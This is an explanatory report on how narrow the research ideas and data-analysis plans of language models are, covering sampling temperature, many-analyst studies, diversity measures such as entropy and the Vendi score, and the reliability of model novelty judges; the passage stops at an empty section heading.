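# Narrow diversity in the research ideas and analysis plans of language models

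## What does it mean for a model's research ideas or analysis plans to be narrow?

Researchers now use large language models to propose research ideas, plan data analyses and, when the model can run code, carry out those analyses. A model's output on such a task is narrow when repeated attempts cover only a small part of the range of answers that a competent person would accept as reasonable. Narrowness is a property of the whole set of answers, and each answer in a narrow set may be good.

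The best-known example of narrow research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which describes a system built to generate far more ideas than needed and then select the best. It produced 4,000 short ideas on a single topic, but only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The share of new ideas fell with each batch and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off, so a longer run would mostly have produced more repeats.

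*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of narrow analysis plans. The study used 150 agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and act on the results. A hundred ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. All the agents received the same ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. One of the study's six questions was whether the market had become more or less efficient, where an efficient price is one that moves like a random walk. Finance has several accepted ways to measure this, including autocorrelation, which is the degree to which one price change predicts the next, and the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals. Autocorrelation was the choice of 87 of the hundred Sonnet agents, while all fifty Opus agents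 chose the variance ratio.

### Why runs differ, and why they still cluster

A run is one independent execution of a model or agent on a task, with no memory of other runs. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents could see one another's files, and some copied other agents' work. For the actual experiment, Gao and Xiao sealed each agent in its own container and gave all of them identical instructions, so runs of the same model could differ only through the model's random sampling of words.

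A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure with the longer text as input. T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens, and a higher one flattens them. With only three candidate tokens, the effect looks like this:

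| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 80% | 59% |
| B | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| C | under 1% | 5% | 15% |

As T approaches zero, the model picks A every time and repeated runs become nearly identical. Many systems also apply a cutoff called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a set share, and drops the rest. With a share of 90% and T = 1, token C would never appear.

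Gao and Xiao left the temperature at 1.0, so a single early random draw could lead an agent to a different measure, different code and a different report. Yet 87 of 100 agents chose autocorrelation, because most of the randomness affects wording. Thousands of different texts can express one idea, and the probability of the idea is the sum of their probabilities. A model can therefore put 87% of its probability on one method without ever writing the same report twice. If each run has an 87% chance of choosing autocorrelation, ten runs will all choose it about one time in four, and someone who stopped at ten might never learn that the model had an alternative.

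Raising the temperature is a crude way to get more varied ideas, because it makes every token choice more random, including the choices that keep grammar and spelling correct. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, note that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and a smaller one built on "time is a weaver."

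In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They also found the responses concentrated, but disputed the earlier description of them. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 responses, and the 36 other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, did not form a second cluster. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

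Research plans are very different from metaphors, but for both it matters how a model's probability is spread across ideas. If a model strongly favors one idea but gives others a small probability, a different prompt may be enough to bring those out, whereas a model that can produce only two ideas would need retraining to produce a third.

### Narrow compared with what?

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between one model repeating itself and different models giving the same answer. The river example involves both. In the trading experiment, agents running the same Claude model nearly all agreed on how to measure efficiency, but the models differed from each other, and the 150 agents together split 87 to 63. Someone who used only Opus would have seen no disagreement. Switching models seems to help much less with metaphors, since most models use the river.

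Pooling results from different models can reveal variety, but it can also hide narrowness in some of them. In a follow-up paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 35 more agents on OpenAI's Codex models. When asked whether trading volume had changed, 34 of the 35 counted shares and one counted dollars, whereas 60 of the 150 Claude agents had counted shares. Saying that AI agents disagree about how to measure volume would therefore describe the Claude agents but not the Codex agents, nearly all of which chose the same measure.

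Comparing models fairly with human researchers is harder, because a hundred human ideas usually come from a hundred people with different training, while a hundred model ideas may come from one model. A single scientist who had to produce a hundred ideas in an afternoon would also repeat themselves, so a model that is less varied than a group of scientists may still be as varied as any one of them. The right comparison depends on how the model is used. If most of a field consults the same model, its ideas replace those of the whole group, so it should be compared with the group.

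Studies disagree on whether models' research ideas are narrower than people's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted ideas by the kind of gap they address and the kind of contribution they make. It found that model ideas were concentrated in a much smaller set of categories than human ideas, mostly ones that involve combining and synthesizing existing work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models puzzles drawn from scientists' papers and compared the models' hypotheses with the scientists' own. Models that answer directly gave hypotheses similar to one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave hypotheses about as varied as the scientists'.

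### Forks, specifications and the multiverse

Analysis plans have a structure that makes their variety easier to count. A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether trading in a fund grew over a decade. The analyst can measure volume in two ways, as dollars or shares, and can use any of three kinds of totals, daily, weekly or monthly. There are four options for days of extreme trading: keep them, drop them, cap their values, or give them less weight. A specification is a choice of one option at every fork, so this example has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 specifications. The multiverse is the set of all defensible specifications for one question and one dataset.

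A fourth fork with five options would bring the total to 120, and real studies have many more forks. Gao and Xiao had an agent list the choices behind ten published studies from a management journal, and it found 10 to 28 decisions and 138 to 266 options per paper. Simple multiplication overcounts, though, because some options don't hold up when checked. A second agent rejected 281 of the 1,857 options as invalid.

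How narrow a model looks depends on whether one measures its choices at each fork or its complete specifications. Suppose a model has a strong analytic default at each of the three forks, meaning an option it takes in most runs when the prompt doesn't settle the choice. It takes the default in 90% of runs at the first fork, 80% at the second and 70% at the third. If the choices are independent, only about half of its runs (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504) take all three defaults, so its complete plans are fairly mixed even though its choices at every fork are lopsided.

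Agents can also make different analysis choices and still get similar results. Another of Gao and Xiao's questions was about the quoted spread, the gap between the best available buying price and the best available selling price. Most Sonnet agents (90%) modeled the spread itself, while most Opus agents (86%) modeled its logarithm. All 150 agents still found that the spread had shrunk, by a median of 6.2% a year, and the middle half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of one another.

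Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation among all 150 volume estimates. Agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Neither group made a mistake. The fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so the same number of dollars bought fewer shares. A less visible choice also changed the direction of the result on the efficiency question. Among agents that used autocorrelation, those that tracked its absolute size found a median rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept its sign found a fall of 0.6%.

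Narrow choices are worrying when a different choice would change the conclusion. The Codex agents agreed closely on the trend in volume. The middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. They agreed because they mostly counted shares. The one Codex agent that counted dollars found growth of 5.8% a year. Without that estimate, readers of the Codex results would have had no sign that the direction of the trend depended on how volume was defined.

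### How much human analysts disagree

Narrowness in a model's analysis plans is meaningful largely because human experts analyze the same data in different ways. The evidence for this variation comes from many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimates were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams therefore disagreed much more about the size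 of the effect and the strength of the evidence than about the direction of the effect. Some teams got the same estimate with different methods. For example, one team used a negative binomial regression with no extra controls, another used a model for binary outcomes with one control and an adjustment for related observations, and both estimated 1.39. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in results.

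Disagreement went further in Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022). *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reported results from 1,253 statistical models, no two of them identical. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew more than one conclusion. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. The organizers coded 107 features of the analyses and the analysts, but these left more than 95% of the variation in results unexplained, whereas a single fork explained about that share of the variation in the Claude agents' volume estimates. Some of that difference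 surely comes from the tasks, because estimating a trend in trading volume leaves far less room for small decisions than analyzing a cross-country survey does.

Later work on AI agents has borrowed the term "nonstandard error" from *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024). A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same analysis were run on different samples of data, while a nonstandard error measures how much it varies when different analysts study the same sample. The paper defines the nonstandard error as the interquartile range (IQR) of the analysts' estimates, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few extreme estimates would distort a standard deviation. If every analyst made the same choices, the nonstandard error would be zero.

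In one study, 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in European stock-index futures. The median estimate of the change in market efficiency was a decline of 1.1% a year, and the nonstandard error, which is the interquartile range (IQR) of the teams' estimates, was 6.7 percentage points. The typical team's standard error was 2.5 percentage points, equivalent to an IQR of about 3.4 if the distribution is bell-shaped. Choice of method thus added about twice as much spread as sampling did. The spread was smaller for hypotheses that required fewer decisions and among papers that peer reviewers rated highly. The participants, all researchers in the field, underestimated the spread.

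## How is the spread of ideas and analyses measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Suppose a model returns ten research ideas for one prompt. Seven are versions of the same idea, and each of the other three is unlike any other in the set. The set contains four distinct ideas, but it is less varied than a set spread more evenly across four ideas. To measure this difference, one has to decide what makes two ideas the same and how much the rare ideas count.

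### Effective numbers

One approach is to sort the ideas into categories, by hand or with a model, and calculate the share p of ideas in each. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, is zero when every idea falls into one category and rises as the ideas spread out. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6.

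Another common version is the inverse of the sum of squared shares, 1/Σp². The sum is the chance that two ideas drawn at random belong to the same category. Here it is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the effective number is about 1.9.

| Measure | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 4 | 4 |
| exp(H) | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1/Σp² | 1.9 | 4 |
| 1/largest share | 1.4 | 4 |

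All four rows come from one formula, (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a higher order q gives more weight to common ideas. Order 0 counts categories, order 2 gives the inverse sum of squares, and the formula approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. At infinite order, only the largest category matters. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates and orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders respond to rare items. Two papers that use different orders could report effective numbers of 1.9 and 2.6 for identical data.

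An effective number also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled their 750 metaphors about time, the effective number was 6.2 if they counted every metaphor in the responses that offered several, and 1.9 if they kept only responses that committed to one. The great majority of those single-metaphor responses used the river, although a value of 1.9 might suggest two equally popular metaphors. Reporting the most common metaphor's share alongside the effective number avoids this misreading.

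### Distances between texts

Labeling thousands of ideas is slow, so many studies use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers and place texts of similar meaning close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the mean pairwise cosine distance is its average over all pairs in a set (45 pairs for ten ideas).

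Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average becomes less sensitive as a set becomes more diverse. If any two ideas were either identical (distance 0) or unrelated (distance 1), doubling the number of distinct ideas in a large, evenly divided set from ten to twenty would raise the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

Duplicate counting gives a more intuitive number. The researcher picks a similarity threshold, goes through the ideas in order, and discards any that are too similar to one already kept. The 2024 count of about 200 distinct ideas among 4,000 was made this way. A stricter or looser threshold would have given a different count.

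Friedman and Dieng's alternative, the Vendi score, needs no threshold. For n ideas, it takes the n × n table of similarities, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, so they can stand in for category shares in the entropy formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If the seven similar ideas in the opening example had a similarity of 1 to each other, and all other pairs had 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, plus six zeros. The score would be 2.6, the same as exp(H).

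In practice, the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt seldom have a similarity of 0, however different the ideas are. Suppose four different ideas have a similarity of 0.7 to one another. One eigenvalue is then 0.775 and the other three are 0.075, which gives a Vendi score of 2.2 instead of 4. Ten such ideas would score 3.2 instead of 10.

### How similar are two different ideas?

The figure of 0.7 comes from the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind." Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. A model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, their baseline, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that models repeat both themselves and one another.

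Answers to unrelated prompts are a weak baseline for judging similarity. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to the same question will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter null, a reference for how much similarity to expect without the effect in question, from pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The answers came from 43 of the original models.

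The researchers identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to cluster the answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different clusters. Because that method uses the same embeddings to define ideas and to measure similarity, they also gave a language model 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and had it label the main idea of each answer from the text alone. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with clusters and 0.70 with labels. The table shows how often pairs passed the thresholds used in the original paper.

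| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by label | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by cluster | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, original paper | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the original paper's figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. The original pairs still exceed the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as the null pairs.

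That gap is weaker evidence than it may look. The original pairs include answers that repeat an idea, while the null excludes such pairs by design, so a gap would appear for any group that sometimes repeats itself, including people. The gap shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people, because neither paper has a usable set of human answers. However, the null also came from models. If models share a writing style within a topic, that could have raised the similarity of different ideas and made the null too strict.

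Duplicate counts can also mislead. With this embedding model and these prompts, a threshold of 0.8 would count 20% to 32% of pairs of different ideas as duplicates. That rate may not hold for research ideas or other embedding models, which would need to be checked separately.

Embedding scores can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of each model's answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. The effective number of labeled ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The label count is also imperfect here, because the share of answers that the labeling model could not classify roughly doubled.

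### Same meaning, different form

Embedding similarity can differ from the similarity readers see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form, with three ratings per pair each time. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a correlation of 0.61. For ratings of form, the correlation with whole-answer embeddings was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

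Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to answers from 18 models. To put the measures on one scale, they compared the average distance between answers from different models (inter), between answers from the same model (intra), and between random answers to any prompts:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

The score N is 1 when two models' answers are no farther apart than two answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers. N was 0.905 for embeddings but only 0.341 for BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. It was about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close an answer. The models expressed similar content in different words and formats.

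With embeddings, answers from different models were 0.176 apart on average and answers from the same model 0.101, so the distance between models was 74% larger. The two distances look almost equal when summarized as an N of 0.905, because random pairs are much further apart (0.895). Qiu and colleagues advise using N to rank measures and reading the raw distances next to it.

The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Among fifteen open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, while the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Repetition within a model increased on most measures. The models also differed in size and design, so the trends have no single explanation. For research ideas, the sentence-level result matters most, because two plans for the same experiment are one idea even if they are formatted differently, and two plans on the same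 topic may describe different experiments.

### Asking a model whether an idea is new

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge novelty. Novelty differs from variety, since a hundred copies of one original idea would all be novel. But AI-scientist systems, which carry a study from idea to written report, use these judgments to filter ideas, and researchers use them to argue that one idea generator is better than another.

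*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested how much these verdicts depend on the setup. It drew on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the team collected 154 ideas from top-rated papers that reviewers had praised as original, 145 from low-rated papers that reviewers had called unoriginal, and 154 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the ideas.

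In one test, language models judged pairs that each contained a praised human idea and a generated one. The researchers told them that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. When the researchers removed the mention of reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same edit lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. GPT-5.4 therefore seemed the more stable judge on human ideas but was the less stable one on generated ideas, which are what people would use it to judge.

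The accuracy figures assume that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it. A computer science professor judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which ideas were generated, and chose the human idea as more novel every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest judge had gotten wrong. The changed verdicts are evidence of errors even without this assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

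Extra resources helped the judges less than one might expect. Giving them related papers improved accuracy by 16 points at most, and only for some models. In one case, a judge rated a combination of two concepts novel, then reversed its verdict after being shown a paper on each concept separately. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 at ten times the cost. Opus 4.6 was fairly accurate when judging single ideas (89 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on novel and non-novel ideas), so some setups do work, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

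The errors also tend to make models' ideas look more novel than they are. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports a strong bias against calling any idea "not novel." Comparisons between two idea generators are also unreliable, because the verdicts can depend on the prompt. In Sternlicht and colleagues' tests, changing the prompt alone reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

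### Measuring the spread of analyses

For analysis plans, the most direct measure is the share of runs that take each option at a fork. The effective-number formulas also apply to these shares. In Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, the Sonnet agents split 87 to 13 between autocorrelation and the variance ratio, which gives 1/(0.87² + 0.13²) = 1.3 effective options. Adding the fifty Opus agents raises the figure to nearly 2, although each model's agents showed little variety when taken alone.

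Jaccard similarity compares two complete specifications by dividing the number of options they share by the number of distinct options that appear in either one. Suppose two specifications both measure trading volume in dollars and use daily totals, but one drops days of extreme trading and the other keeps them. They share two of four options, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5, even though they agree on two of three decisions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, computed it over 174 yes-or-no choices and found a median of 0.70 between models fitted by Codex agents, compared with about 0.45 between those of human teams.

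Jaccard similarity treats every choice as equally important. If the second specification had kept the rule for extreme days and switched from dollars to shares, the score would still be 0.5, even though that switch reversed the trend in Gao and Xiao's data.

The interquartile range (IQR) of the estimates captures such consequences, but it can change abruptly. In the same data, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares and the rest counted dollars, so one quartile fell in each group and the IQR was the distance between the groups, 10.7 percentage points. If only 30 agents had counted shares, both quartiles would have fallen in the dollar group and the IQR would have been close to zero. Fewer than a quarter of the agents can therefore reach the opposite conclusion with little effect on the IQR.

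To find out which fork is responsible for a spread, researchers calculate the share of variance it explains. They group the estimates by the option taken, and divide the variation between the group averages by the total variation:

share explained = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (y_i − m)²

Here n_g and m_g are the size and average of group g, y_i is each estimate, and m is the overall average. The 95% figure for the choice between dollars and shares is a proportion of this kind. A fork with a low proportion can still be important. If all 150 agents had counted dollars, the same fork would have explained none of the variation in the estimates.

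### Forks that a checklist misses

These calculations require a list of forks, which researchers usually write themselves. The team that ran a large set of AI analyses of the soccer red-card data sorted its agents' choices into 21 predefined slots, but a third of the 1,120 recorded items fit none of them. Runs that look identical on such a list may differ in ways it leaves out.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) built the list from the analyses themselves, using 204 of those AI analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 by human teams. Its software uses language models to pick out the lines of each script that carry out an analytic choice. It then merges two choices into one option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script, except as a robustness check.

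This produced 3,946 individual choices, which reduced to 777 options at 317 decision points. The list covered at least ten of the eleven decision points in the earlier team's curated codebook, but 60% of its most common decision points had no counterpart there, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. The list also revealed choices such as trying out specifications outside the submitted code and turning off all software warnings.

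Written reports alone revealed about 64% of the choices in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones, so a checklist filled in without reading the code would miss many of them.

The total of 317 forks is a poor measure of variety. Repeating the last stage on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, and the software tends to split doubtful cases, which inflates the count. The common forks were much more stable. A second full build reproduced all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached.

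Balaji and colleagues call 17 forks "pivotal" because at least a quarter of the analyses reach them and they have more than 1.5 effective options. Their formula counts "never reached this fork" as an option, so a fork that 60% of analyses reach would qualify even if they all made the same choice there, with 1/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 1.9 effective options. The share of analyses that choose each actual option is a safer guide to disagreement.

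A model using the agents' choices at 36 forks predicted 29% of the variance in whether held-out analyses supported the hypothesis, but only 8% of the variance in the estimated effect. The choice of how to calculate standard errors contributed most to predicting the verdicts, which makes sense because standard errors can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate. The agents chose their own combinations of options, so these figures show association and don't establish that changing one option would change the verdict.

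### What a sound comparison needs

To show that models are narrower than people, researchers need a sample of people who received the same task and instructions. Such samples are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced answers in a small pilot but discarded them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Older many-analyst studies avoid this problem. *AI "Errors"* (Menkveld, 2026) describes giving AI systems the same instructions as the 164 human teams that had analyzed European futures data before AI tools were in use. Menkveld treats the human results as a "gold standard" but acknowledges that this is debatable.

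A measure also needs a calibrated baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of their 25 models on average, and read this as a sign that models converge. The number would be one if each model's answers were completely separate from the others', and about 22 if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is between these extremes, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied writers. Similarity thresholds also need calibration, which researchers could provide by having people judge which pairs of research ideas are really the same.

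Sample sizes must also match. If four categories have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, five draws include 2.2 categories on average, while fifty include almost all four. A group of fifty humans would therefore look more varied than five model runs even if both drew from the same distribution. Matching the number of runs may not be enough, because one run can report many estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues compared groups of 20, but the Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates, the Codex runs 359 and the human teams 342. They weighted each run or team equally when calculating percentages of significant results, so that an agent that tried more specifications did not count for more.

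## How soon does a model repeat itself when asked for many research ideas?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* still reports the best-documented case of a model running out of research ideas. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, generated 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested it on seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models.

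Claude first collected up to 120 papers on the topic from Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and scored each one for relevance and interest. Each prompt for new ideas contained six example ideas, ten papers drawn at random from those that scored high, and the titles of all the ideas Claude had already written, with an instruction not to repeat them. The 4,000 ideas were therefore not generated independently, and Claude repeated itself even though the prompt listed its earlier ideas.

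The researchers set the similarity threshold for duplicates at 0.8 after reading pairs of ideas, but the count depends only on embedding distance.

### What a flattening curve implies

On average, Claude wrote 20 ideas for every distinct one. The next distinct idea would have cost more than that, because new ideas became rarer with each batch, but the total of 200 doesn't show how much more. Imagine an "even" model with 200 possible ideas, all equally likely, and a "lopsided" model with 20 favorites that make up 95% of its output and 1,000 rare ideas that share the other 5%. If every run is independent, the expected number of distinct ideas grows like this:

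| Ideas requested | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 21 |
| 200 | 127 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 69 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 201 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 350 |

After 4,000 requests, the two models have produced almost the same number of distinct ideas. The even model has produced all of its ideas, while the lopsided model still has more than 800 unseen ones, and about one request in 24 would produce one of them. Someone who stopped at 200 requests would have thought the lopsided model far narrower, although it has five times as many ideas. Claude's curve, which had leveled off by then, looks more like the even model's.

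Anyone sampling a model can estimate, without drawing the whole curve, how likely the next idea is to be new. In independent runs, this chance is roughly the share of ideas so far that have appeared exactly once, a rule known as the Good–Turing estimate. For example, if only 40 of 1,000 ideas have appeared exactly once, the chance is about 4%.

The duplicate test may explain some of the leveling. It compares each new idea with every earlier one, so the risk of a false match grows with the list, and even a model that never repeated itself could appear to run out of new ideas. If two different ideas on the same topic had a 1% chance of exceeding the similarity threshold, and each comparison were independent, a new idea compared with 200 earlier ones would be wrongly marked as a duplicate 87% of the time.

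Generating more ideas also helps little if nobody can pick out the good ones. The Stanford system ranked its ideas by having Claude compare them in pairs. Its choices agreed with human reviewers' scores 53.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. When Si chose the best 49 ideas by hand, only 17 matched the ranker's choices.

Reviewers' opinions of an unexecuted idea are also an unreliable guide to its quality. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned ideas. Reviewers of the finished projects scored human ideas above model ideas on many measures, although reviewers in the earlier study had judged the model's ideas more novel.

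### What 26 models propose for the same puzzle

Two large studies from 2026 tested newer models. Neither one drew a saturation curve, but both measured how widely models' ideas spread.

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computing, partly because its papers are common in training data. A model extracted the scientific puzzle, some background and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers discarded puzzles that revealed the authors' answer, then asked 26 models to propose as many hypotheses for each remaining puzzle as the authors had.

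The main comparison shows how much models resemble one another, not how often one repeats itself, because each model answered only once per paper. Hypotheses for the same paper were most alike among the 19 models that answered without a separate reasoning step.

To remove the similarity that comes from a shared topic, Bao and colleagues also subtracted the embedding of the puzzle from the embedding of each hypothesis. The resulting list of numbers represents what the hypothesis added. They compressed these lists to two or three dimensions and measured how widely each model's additions spread across papers. With one common compression method, the average spread was 0.09 for non-reasoning models and 0.15 for the seven reasoning models. The reasoning models also had the wider spread with other methods, with a second embedding model, and on a separate set of 10,000 journal articles from 2026.

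Reasoning models were about as varied as the scientists only in the sense that the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that the two are equally varied, especially with only seven reasoning models, and the equivalence tests that Bao and colleagues describe concern other findings. They compressed the embeddings because differences would have been hard to detect across all 768 original dimensions. All their results on spread depend on embeddings, which they acknowledge cannot separate the object of a study from its proposed mechanism.

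One robustness check comes closer to testing whether a model repeats itself. For 10,000 papers, each model generated hypotheses again, this time from the paper's full introduction, with or without the related-work section, instead of a short summary. The researchers compressed the embeddings of the hypotheses, and the new ones were in almost exactly the same positions as the old ones. But the compression method keeps close neighbors together, so two different hypotheses about the same paper could also have ended up in almost the same position.

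#### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The study's clearest example of a missing kind of idea is the substantive null hypothesis, which predicts that an effect is absent. This example doesn't depend on embeddings. One paper, for instance, predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how they felt about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would warm their feelings, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan they were.

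Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so less than 0.4% of the time. Models that searched the web rarely proposed one either. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. If a model proposed nulls at a rate of 0.4% for every puzzle, a user would need 250 responses on average to see one.

The gap is large in relative terms but involves less than 1% of papers. The prompt's request for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses may also have contributed, because null results are hard to publish. But the scientists presumably wanted to publish too, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

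#### What scientists chose

Bao and colleagues then asked scientists to rate five of the models' hypotheses, each scientist judging hypotheses about their own paper. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The researchers had picked the five to be as different from one another as possible, so the scientists did not see how repetitive the full set was.

When scientists rated a hypothesis one point more likely to be true on a nine-point scale, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher. The increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also favored hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses than junior scientists who gave the same ratings. These preferences can narrow research even when the suggestions are varied. The scientists knew that AI had written the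 hypotheses, and stated willingness may not predict which projects people start.

Models were poor at predicting the scientists' ratings. The best judge, which could search the web, had a correlation of at most 0.35 with those ratings. Giving a judge the scientist's own hypotheses as a persona helped in most settings, but it did not significantly help the judge with web search and made that judge less accurate on novelty. These small gains from retrieval and personas were in evaluating hypotheses, and they are not evidence that either technique makes a model's own hypotheses more varied.

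### Does reading different papers help?

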